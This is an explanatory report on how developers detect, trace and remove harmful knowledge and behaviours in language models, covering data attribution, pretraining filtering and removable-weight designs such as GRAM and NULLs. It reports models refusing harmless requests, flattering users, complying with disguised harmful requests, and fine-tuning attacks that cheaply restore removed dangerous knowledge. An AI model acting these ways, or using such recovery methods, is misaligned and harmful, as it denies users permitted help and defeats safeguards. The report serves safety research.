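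The veltrane fact could work the same way. One neuron might respond to unstable compounds, another to temperature limits, and a third might promote numbers in the low forties. The model would answer 41 °C when all three are active together, even though none of them is about veltrane. An editor would do better to weaken the connections that combine them, and clean neurons would make it easier to choose which ones. ROME is already an attempt at something like this, but it doesn't use information about what the individual neurons do.

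Nanda raised a related problem, which is that knowing what each neuron usually does would not reveal every harmful combination. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one that represents socks.

A developer could understand 96 to 98% of a network's neurons and still miss a route to the harmful content. In models the size of those that Shone and Dunlap tested for unlearning, the remaining 2 to 4% would be roughly 9,000 to 18,000 neurons. In several of those models, a few dozen neurons were enough to bring back some of the suppressed answers.

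Readable neurons have uses other than removing harmful content. Shone and Dunlap used them to identify harmful text. This usually worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labelled examples tended to do better. The neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

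Some of the excitement about Goodfire's essay was about changing a model's tendencies more than its facts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a future in which developers simply deactivate the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deceiving, but cautions that Cammarata may be wrong about his result or what it means. Cammarata does not expect to find a single deception neuron. He thinks "deception" is a useful starting label for behaviour that probably has several smaller components, and that researchers will have to look inside the model to identify them.

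## Can a bad behaviour be traced to the training data that caused it?

If a developer knows which training examples caused a bad behaviour, it can remove or relabel them and repeat the stage of training that used them. The new model never learns the behaviour from those examples, so the fix addresses the cause. Repeating one stage of post-training also costs far less than pretraining again.

The hard part is finding a few thousand bad examples among hundreds of thousands. Examples that resemble the bad behaviour did not necessarily cause it, so the best test is to change them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Few researchers outside the labs can do this, because most developers publish neither their training data nor the copies of the model saved between training stages.

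### A fault in OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes both for its OLMo models. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used them to trace a fault in the version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused almost every harmful request in their test. After preference training with DPO, it still refused the plain requests, but it gave a harmful response 7.63% of the time when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The version with 32 billion weights did so 25% of the time.

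Ai2 introduced this fault by accident when it built the 378,341 preference pairs. It collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. When the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, training on the pair pushed OLMo towards complying.

### Ranking the training pairs

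Xiao and Aranguri's method turns both the fault and each training pair into a direction in the model's activations, then looks for pairs that point the same way as the fault. Write h(p, r) for the average activation at one layer while the model reads answer r to prompt p. All the activations come from the copy of the model saved before DPO. For a prompt p that the model answers differently after DPO, the behaviour vector is

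b = h(p, answer after DPO) − h(p, answer before DPO).

For a training pair with prompt q, the pair's vector is

d = h(q, preferred answer) − h(q, rejected answer).

The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ × ‖d‖).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed.

To get a reliable b, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 that produced harmful answers only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction. They averaged the behaviour vectors for those 150 prompts and added the result to the pre-DPO model's activations. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% for requests with a formatting instruction but hardly changed for plain requests. The vector therefore seems to capture this particular fault rather than harmfulness in general.

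Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the ranking works. Suppose the first measures how long an answer is and the second measures how far it complies with a harmful request. Let b be (3, 4), and take three training pairs:

| Pair | Vector d | b · d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a compliant answer preferred to a refusal | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| B: a much longer, more cautious answer preferred | (24, −10) | 32 | 0.25 |
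| C: a refusal preferred to a compliant answer | (0, −2) | −8 | −0.80 |

A is the pair to remove, because it has the highest score after dividing by the lengths of the vectors. B has the largest dot product only because its vector is so long. Swapping A's preferred and rejected answers would change its vector to (−4, −3) and its score to −0.96, so training on the pair would then teach the model to refuse.

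### Retraining on the changed data

The pairs at the top of the real ranking looked like A. Xiao and Aranguri removed up to 30,000 of them, about 8% of the data, and reran DPO from the earlier copy. They did the same with three other rankings: a random one, one by an AI judge that compared how toxic the two answers were, and one by LESS, an established method that compares the weight changes different examples would cause. The table gives the rate of harmful responses after retraining.

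| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% | $30 |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% | $320 |
| AI judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% | $500 |
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% | none |

Removing the 30,000 selected pairs cut the rate of bad behaviour, originally 7.63%, by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Removing the same number of pairs at random made little difference, which is strong evidence that the selected pairs helped cause the behaviour.

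Tracing does not account for the whole 78% reduction from swapping, because swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate by 35%. With 12,000 swapped pairs, the vector method left the rate at 6.33%, which was worse than random swapping. It also did worse than the AI judge and LESS when only 3,000 pairs were removed. Its advantage appeared only with the largest changes to the data. Random removal moved the rate up or down by as much as one percentage point, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

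The lower cost is clearer, though the $30 covers only the ranking. Finding the 150 prompts required generating about 3.2 million answers, a step the AI judge's ranking did not need.

Removing pairs barely changed the model's scores for mathematics and instruction-following. Swapping 30,000 pairs lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 6.8% to 11.2%.

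Some of the 20 source models had supplied more than their share of bad pairs. Removing everything from four of them reduced the fault by 85% in the best case. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a later write-up of the study by Goodfire, the company where Aranguri works, gives the figure as 84%. This method is blunt, because those four models had supplied about a quarter of the preferred answers, but a developer could use it without ranking any more pairs.

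All of this depended on knowing what fault to look for. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find unknown faults by comparing random user prompts with random training pairs and grouping those with similar scores. The groups included compliance with harmful requests, heavier use of bold text and wordier greetings. In OLMo 3, a newer model, the same approach led them to harmful role-play. The model went along with it 39.3% of the time before DPO and 70.0% after. A person still has to read the groups and decide which ones matter. Goodfire does not claim that grouping alone would have found the formatting fault again.

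### Predicting what preference data will teach

Developers would rather find bad preference pairs before training on them. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, published in June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire tried to predict a preference dataset's effects in advance. They used the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a dataset of roughly 260,000 pairs used to train OLMo 3.

They ran the answers through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in each one. They then grouped features that tend to occur together, because a single behaviour often involves several. For each pair and each group they calculated

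u = (features active in the preferred answer − features active in the rejected answer) / features in the group.

If a group has four features, and three are active only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, u is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. A group with a high average u should become more active after training.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after to measure how much each group had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes between groups (R² = 0.9).

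That result is impressive but narrow. It concerns the activity of internal features, not how often the model does something harmful, and the test prompts came from the same dataset. Broad changes in style, such as formatting and an assistant-like tone, are easier to predict than rare behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, R² fell to 0.58. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data (around 260 pairs).

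Even so, the predictions pointed to real faults. Dolci contained many pairs that preferred compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after DPO. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a question about an illegal weapon modification, supposedly for a thriller, which the model refused before DPO and tried to answer afterwards. The method also found behaviours that few people would think to test for. The model learned to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, to invent web links on sensitive subjects, and to write fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish.

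### Changing what the model learns

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop the model learning an unwanted behaviour. They could filter the data, or steer the model's activations during training, as in the persona-vector experiments. They could add a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave it out later, so that the model links the behaviour to the prompt. Or they could subtract a penalty from the reward:

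r′ = r − λ × s,

where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the behaviour, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a refusal has 1.5. If s is 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the refusal, a λ of 1 cuts the harmful answer's reward to 1, and training now favours the refusal.

As a check, they planted a fault by rewriting 5% of the examples to mention goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers on a set of general tests. All four methods greatly reduced these mentions.

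The reward penalty worked best on the safety fault. In four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. A large enough penalty can train a model to do the opposite of the bad behaviour, whereas filtering can only remove the data that teaches it. The extra prompt gave no consistent improvement.

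Faults tied to one kind of prompt were much harder to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to fix four, but only invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount, and they remained above their level before DPO. Filtering questionable fan fiction out of the preference data did not fully work either. The researchers found many more such stories in the data for the earlier supervised fine-tuning, and suspect that other preference pairs strengthened what the model had already learned there. A developer who traces a fault to one stage may therefore have to go back to an earlier one.

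Goodfire is building these methods into a product, so outside tests would be valuable. In its own published account of the work, Ai2 (2026) agrees that part of the safety loss came from pairs in Dolci, but it describes Goodfire's experiments and did not repeat them.

### Faults that corrective data creates

The bad pairs in OLMo's data had the wrong labels, but a dataset can cause a fault even when every example in it is correct. Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model may learn the wrong cue for when to use that behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", the model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts but never rejected "Can 2+5=7?", so the wording seems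 to have triggered the denial.

They built SURF to find such faults, and it requires only prompt access to a model. Given a description of a fault, SURF combines features such as "uses formal vocabulary" into new prompts, scores the model's answers, and reuses the features that produced the worst ones. The table shows how many of the 75 prompts left at the end of each search produced a real fault.

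| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Solves a problem but ignores the user's other needs, such as distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 100% |

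SURF searches for failures, so 100% means that it found 75 prompts that all triggered the fault, not that Sonnet 4.5 refused every harmless request. When Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts and asked each version 100 times, most kinds of fault still appeared in tens of percent of the answers. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the faults in Claude models much rarer but did not eliminate them.

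Tülu 3, Ai2's open version of Llama 3.1, was the only model for which Murray and colleagues could look for the cause in the training data. Their tracing tool, TURF, uses a language model to write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. To trace a faulty answer, TURF takes the description that best captures it, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers, and counts which features the prompts for those answers share.

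One dataset of about 11,000 prompts was meant to make Tülu less sycophantic by teaching it to correct users. About 250 of these prompts asked when someone had invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to deny the claim in any question of this form, so it wrongly told users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on different mixtures of training data. Removing the false-invention questions reduced the denials of true facts, and so did adding similar questions about true inventions. With every mixture, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Adding balanced examples may often be the better fix, since the model still learns what the developer wanted to teach it.

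Other faults had equally ordinary causes. Tülu sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code, apparently because words such as "elucidate" appeared mostly in a coding dataset. In a collection of about 940,000 examples, 220 about its own identity led it to name Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models too. In one mathematics dataset, many questions used the typesetting language LaTeX and most answers used a software tool that Tülu did not have. Adding LaTeX to other questions made Tülu answer as if it had used the tool 50% more often, and its accuracy fell.

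Later training with DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which. The habits also appeared in the versions of Tülu with 70 and 405 billion weights.

### Tracing inside closed labs

Several of the researchers behind *Chunky Post-Training* work at Anthropic, but the paper does not trace any of Claude's faults to Anthropic's data. Labs have everything they need to do this tracing but publish little about it. One published example is Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training tasks, which tested a suspected cause of its models' break-ins.

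OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more complete case, involving a fault that Goodfire later imitated. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. It then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with those words higher.

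The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks some of the rewarded answers became training examples, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to that model's prompt.

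This is good evidence that at least one closed lab traces faults and acts on what it finds. But OpenAI did not report a retraining experiment like Xiao and Aranguri's. Goblins are also unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for the word, while no similar search term exists for a model's compliance with disguised harmful requests.

### Why pretraining data is harder

All of these studies traced faults to post-training, so they deal much more with when a model complies, flatters or contradicts than with the knowledge it contains.

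Xiao and Aranguri's method cannot be applied directly to pretraining data, because ordinary text has no preferred and rejected answers to subtract. They also had not tested it on supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Ranking pretraining data would also cost far more because there is so much of it. If each preference pair contains 1,000 tokens and a pretraining collection contains 4 trillion, a ranking that cost $30 for the pairs would cost about $317,000 for the collection at the same cost per token.

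A large lab has the resources to do that. Confirming the result would take far more computation, because the developer would have to pretrain the model again without the suspect documents, perhaps several times to compare different rankings. There may also be no small group of documents from which the model learned a fact, as in the earlier example of eleven papers that all gave veltrane's explosion temperature.

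## Can a model be trained so that dangerous knowledge can be taken out later?

A developer that decides before pretraining which subjects are too dangerous does not have to search the trained model for knowledge of them. It can filter documents on those subjects out of the training data, or train on them but confine most of what the model learns from them to weights the developer can delete. Researchers have tested filtering more, so they judge the newer methods by how closely their results match those of filtering.

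### Leaving the documents out

*Deep Ignorance*, a study by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested filtering training data for language models with 6.9 billion weights. The filter first searched for keywords that another language model had compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passed, so a simple text search cleared about 92% of the pretraining collection. A small classifier then separated dual-use biology from ordinary biology in the remaining documents. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

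The team trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data. For the two principal filtered models, the team removed every document caught by the keyword list from the main training run, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. The filtering differed in a short final phase on higher-quality text. The stricter filter removed 9.4% of the documents in that phase, while the other used the classifier to let harmless ones back in and removed 5.0%.

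Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the team compared the probabilities a model gave to the text of each answer, without listing the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that CIR later outperformed, lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions further than filtering did.

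Filtering's advantage appeared when the team tried to put the knowledge back. The team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text similar to what it had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and circuit breaking stopped working even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models learned nothing about the removed subject from Wikipedia and took the longest to learn it from the biology text. Training on deliberately false biology did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

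An experiment at Anthropic had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then pretrained models from scratch. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering reduced the model's margin over random guessing by about a third. If guessing scored 25%, for example, a model that would have scored 40% without filtering would score 35% with it. The model kept its useful abilities.

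A filter that drops whole documents also loses the harmless passages in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. They also found that filtering became more effective as models grew.

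Several large developers have said they filter pretraining data for harmful content. When *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, none of them had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how well the filter worked.

### How durable is filtering?

A protein language model learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Such models are useful in biotechnology, but they might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and developers usually release the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model, on data with and without viral proteins. These versions had between 8 million and 3 billion weights.

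In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the score was the correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements. Filtering lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left its score on other proteins almost unchanged. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it.

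The loss was also uneven. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while scores on the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

The researchers reversed the loss cheaply by training the largest filtered model on the missing viral proteins. It caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences after $47 to $79 of computing time. Even without any viral data, fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of other proteins closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations, though the unfiltered model still scored higher after the same training. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective" but "not durable". They trained only one model of each kind, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Scale and several research partners had warned that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques can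 recover it.

The protein study and *Deep Ignorance* seem to reach opposite conclusions because they judged durability by different standards. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with post-training safeguards, which fail much sooner. The protein study considered how much an attacker would have to spend to reverse the filtering. It estimated that doing so in the 6.9-billion-weight language model would also cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable text.

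A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the long attack on the language model used about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). Restoring the largest protein model took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. However, *Deep Ignorance* presents the language attack's 10,000 steps as an amount its models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as roughly the most that recovery would take.

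There are still reasons to expect filtering to last longer in language models. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, in nearly the form that a protein model trains on. Someone who wants to teach a chatbot about a weapon must find and select the right documents, some of which may not be public. The recovery estimates for both kinds of model leave out this work. Filtering probably also lasts longer in larger models. Recovery took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs in the two smallest protein models and hundreds of times as much in the largest. Commercial chatbots are much larger still, though nobody has shown that the trend continues that far.

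### Putting the knowledge in removable weights

Filtering the pretraining data produces one model with one set of abilities. If a developer filters out virology, vaccine researchers lose it along with everyone else. Offering researchers a model trained on virology and everyone else a model without it would take two pretraining runs, and each further combination of subjects would take another.

In December 2025 Shilov, Cloud and colleagues proposed selective gradient masking (SGTM) as a way around this. A gradient is the set of adjustments that training calculates for the weights. SGTM trains on the dangerous text but masks some of the adjustments, so that the knowledge collects in one part of the network. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls that part a removable slice of the model's weights.

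Roland and colleagues developed the idea further in July 2026 with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add extra neurons to the MLP in every layer and divide them into modules, one for each dangerous subject. Everything else in the network, including the original MLPs, is the core. If h is the signal entering an MLP, the output is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …,

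where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In their main experiment each layer had 6,400 core neurons and four modules of 640 neurons.

The label on each batch of training text determines which parts make the prediction and which parts learn from it:

| Training text | Parts that predict | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one randomly chosen module 20% of the time | Every part that predicted |
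| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the core half of the time |

The other subjects work like virology. Suppose there were a module for explosives and the model was training on a paper about veltrane. The core would already supply the grammar and general chemistry needed to predict most of the words, and the module would learn the 41 °C figure. To remove the subject, the developer sets the module's m to 0 or deletes its neurons before releasing the weights.

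In the main experiment, the core learned from about half of the dual-use text, so some of the dual-use knowledge could end up there. Anthropic simplifies this in its summary by describing the core as frozen whenever the model learns from such text. Freezing the core every time separates the subjects more but also makes the model worse at everything else.

### Measuring what is missing

Roland and colleagues measured success by how well a model predicts text. Small differences in prediction error are hard to interpret, so they converted them into amounts of training. They took an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data, and recorded its loss on each subject as training went on. To these measurements they fitted a curve,

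L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^−α,

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for that subject. Running the curve backwards gives L⁻¹(x), the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach loss x. The compute ratio is then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model).

A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts the subject as well as the fully trained ordinary one. A ratio of 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, a loss just 5% higher gives a ratio of 1.05^−10, or about 0.61.

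Removal can have worked even when the ratio is well above zero, because most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which a model can predict without knowing any virology. The realistic target is the ratio of a filtered model, which never trained on the subject.

The researchers began with models of 26 million weights, trained on computer-written children's stories, and treated four story topics as the dangerous subjects. They compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods. In the adapter method, the developer trains a model on filtered data and then trains a small set of add-on weights on each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method for finished models, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible words when it reads forget text, while preserving its predictions on other text. The table gives the average compute ratios.

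| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column. MaxEnt seemed to remove part of each topic, but a short fine-tuning attack restored nearly all of it. The adapter method had the lowest ratios on removed topics but was clearly worse at general stories.

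In these small models, removal worked less well when the core learned from the four topics. The ratio on removed topics was 0.69 when the core never learned from them and 0.89 when it always did. The ratio on general stories also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97. The results in the table come from models whose core learned from 30% of the topic batches.

Turning on a random module during general training trains the modules on ordinary text. Without this step, the core's ratio on general stories was 0.98 by itself but only 0.87 with a module on. When a random module was turned on every time, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio without them fell to 0.79.

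### The test on real dual-use text

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included scientific papers in the same format so that a model without the virology module would not do badly just because it had never seen a paper.

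GRAM again performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth as much training. One of those models was trained only on the general data, and the other four were each trained on the general data plus one subject. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. The adapter method did roughly as well as GRAM in this experiment.

The researchers then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. GRAM and the filtered models mostly withstood this, but MaxEnt did not, which suggests it had only suppressed the knowledge.

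That comparison is good evidence against MaxEnt but weaker evidence against unlearning in general. MaxEnt was the only method for finished models in the test, which left out stronger candidates such as CIR. The attack was also small. The one in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models.

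### Sixteen versions from one training run

Each module can be on or off regardless of the others, so four modules give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the model:

| Modules on | Number of versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The public model |
| One | 4 | Virology only, for a vaccine laboratory |
| Two | 6 | Virology and cybersecurity |
| Three | 4 | Everything except nuclear physics |
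| Four | 1 | The full model |

Producing all of these by filtering would take sixteen training runs. With GRAM, a company could keep one set of weights on its servers and choose which modules to use based on who is asking.

This works only if the modules do not interfere with one another, which was a risk because training never turns on more than one at a time. But with all four on, the model predicted virology as well as it did with only the virology module on. The adapters got worse at every subject when combined. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why GRAM does better here. A module can also be partly on. As its m was raised from 0 to 1, the model's ability in that subject rose smoothly and its general ability did not change.

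### When half the labels are missing

A developer with trillions of tokens cannot label them all correctly. To test how much this matters, the researchers hid half of the labels when training models with 400 million weights. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled text as general, so the core learned from any virology papers in it. For GRAM, the researchers added one rule: unlabelled text turns on and trains every part of the network.

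With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapter method. But its general ability was also slightly lower, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

The likely explanation is an effect researchers call absorption. Once the virology module has learned some virology from labelled papers, it responds most strongly to an unlabelled virology paper and learns the most from it, which leaves less for the core to learn. Nobody has tested this directly in GRAM.

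This is GRAM's best result compared with filtering, since real filters miss documents. But the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as papers in another language or forum posts that avoid technical terms. If all the labelled virology came from journals, the module might absorb much less from forum posts. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future work.

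### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training data in step with model size. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. In larger models, the compute ratio on removed subjects was lower, and fine-tuning restored less of the removed knowledge.

Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models also learn more of what is specific to virology, so they lose more when the virology data is missing.

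Part of the improvement under attack comes from how the test was designed. The attack used the same half a million tokens for every model size, while the largest model had trained on about 100 times as much data as the smallest. The two largest sizes also had only one run each, so their results are less certain.

Even when the compute ratio falls, a larger model can still know more about the removed subject than a smaller one. Suppose deleting the module raises a small model's loss on virology text from 3.0 to 3.1, and a large model's from 2.4 to 2.7. The large model's predictions worsen more, but they are still better than the small model's were before the deletion. Roland and colleagues confirm that their larger models remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. For safety, absolute performance matters more than the comparison with an ordinary model, because an attacker cares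 about how much help the model can give.

### A switch for every document

GRAM suits a few broad subjects. But a publisher may want a developer to remove a single article, and giving each of millions of articles its own module would make the network enormous. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) addressed this problem in June with a design called NULLs, described in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*.

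Each layer's MLP has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. Every source, such as a Wikipedia article, activates its own set of 100 sinks. A random-number generator picks the set using the article's title as its starting value, so the same title always gives the same set. Two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks.

Nobody labels which facts are specific to one article. Suppose only one article gives veltrane's explosion temperature, 41 °C. The shared neurons learn from that article too, but training on every other article changes them and disturbs what they have learned. Each sink is active for only one article in 80, so the sinks retain the temperature better and learn it first. Once the model predicts it correctly, training has little error left to correct, and any trace of the temperature in the shared neurons fades.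 If eleven articles give the temperature, the shared neurons are trained on it often enough to learn it. Switching off one article's sinks would then leave the temperature in the model, as retraining without that article would.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average of several plausible wrong ones, after adjusting for length. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere. Its results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged facts in related articles about as fast as facts in the target article.

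The researchers trained a second model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They also trained a control model without the books, which most unlearning studies lack. After they switched off the Harry Potter sinks, the second model relearned the books at about the same rate as the control learned them. Fine-tuning reversed unlearning by negative preference optimization (NPO) within 10 steps. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model of the same size.

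This is strong evidence of removal only while the sinks stay off, because the weights still contain the knowledge. With an open-weight model, anyone who had the title and the code could regenerate the set of sinks and turn them back on. A developer can prevent this by deleting the sink neurons, but in the Wikipedia model each sink serves about 75,000 articles, and deleting the sinks of 55 articles would disable about half the pool. Permanent deletion therefore makes more sense for a few large sources than for a stream of individual requests.

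The method also requires choosing which sinks to activate for each question. In the experiments, the researchers knew which article contained the answer, but a chatbot would have to work this out.

### Obstacles to using these methods

GRAM and NULLs both require the developer to define, before training begins, what might need to be removed later. If researchers discover a year later that veltrane is dangerous and it had no module, most of the knowledge about it will be in the core, and the developer will have to use unlearning or retraining. The definitions also limit how precisely the developer can remove something. Deleting a virology module removes useful virology along with the dangerous kind, and entanglement may make some subjects impossible to separate cleanly.

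Neither method has been shown to work after post-training. The models in these experiments only continue text. To turn one into a chatbot, a developer would have to train it on instructions and preferences, which would change its weights and could weaken or reinforce the separation. Ghosal et al. and Roland et al. both leave open which would happen. Until someone finds out, neither method is ready for a commercial assistant.

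Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. GRAM would complicate an already complicated training process. The evidence for it consists of prediction scores on models much smaller than commercial ones, and nobody has tested whether deleting a module makes a model less useful to someone planning an attack.

Even if dangerous knowledge were completely removed from a model, a user could still supply it in a prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well without having learned the material. A GRAM model with its module deleted would presumably do the same. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely stopped them from answering this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the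 information.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to get the information, though a capable model could still help them apply it. The weakness could even be useful to a company that hosts its own model. The company could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, store it in a separate database and connect the model to that database only for approved users.

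## What tools would close the gap, and how far along is each?

To remove harmful content rather than suppress it, a developer has to detect the fault, find its source and change only that source. The developer then has to prove that the change worked, keep it in place through later updates and record it so that others can check it. Researchers have built something for each of these six jobs, but mostly on small models, and none of the studies described so far did all six.

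Faults that nobody thought to look for are the hardest to detect. Model diff amplification finds some of them by exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model. The nearest tool for recording how a model was trained is proof of training, which lets a developer use cryptography to show how it trained the model.

| Job | Requirement | Nearest existing tool | Largest scale shown | What is missing |
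|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Find rare faults that nobody listed in advance | Model diff amplification | About 8 billion weights | A measure of how common the fault is; faults from pretraining |
| Find its source | Identify the data or weights that cause it | Data attribution for post-training | About 940,000 training examples | A tested, affordable method for pretraining data |
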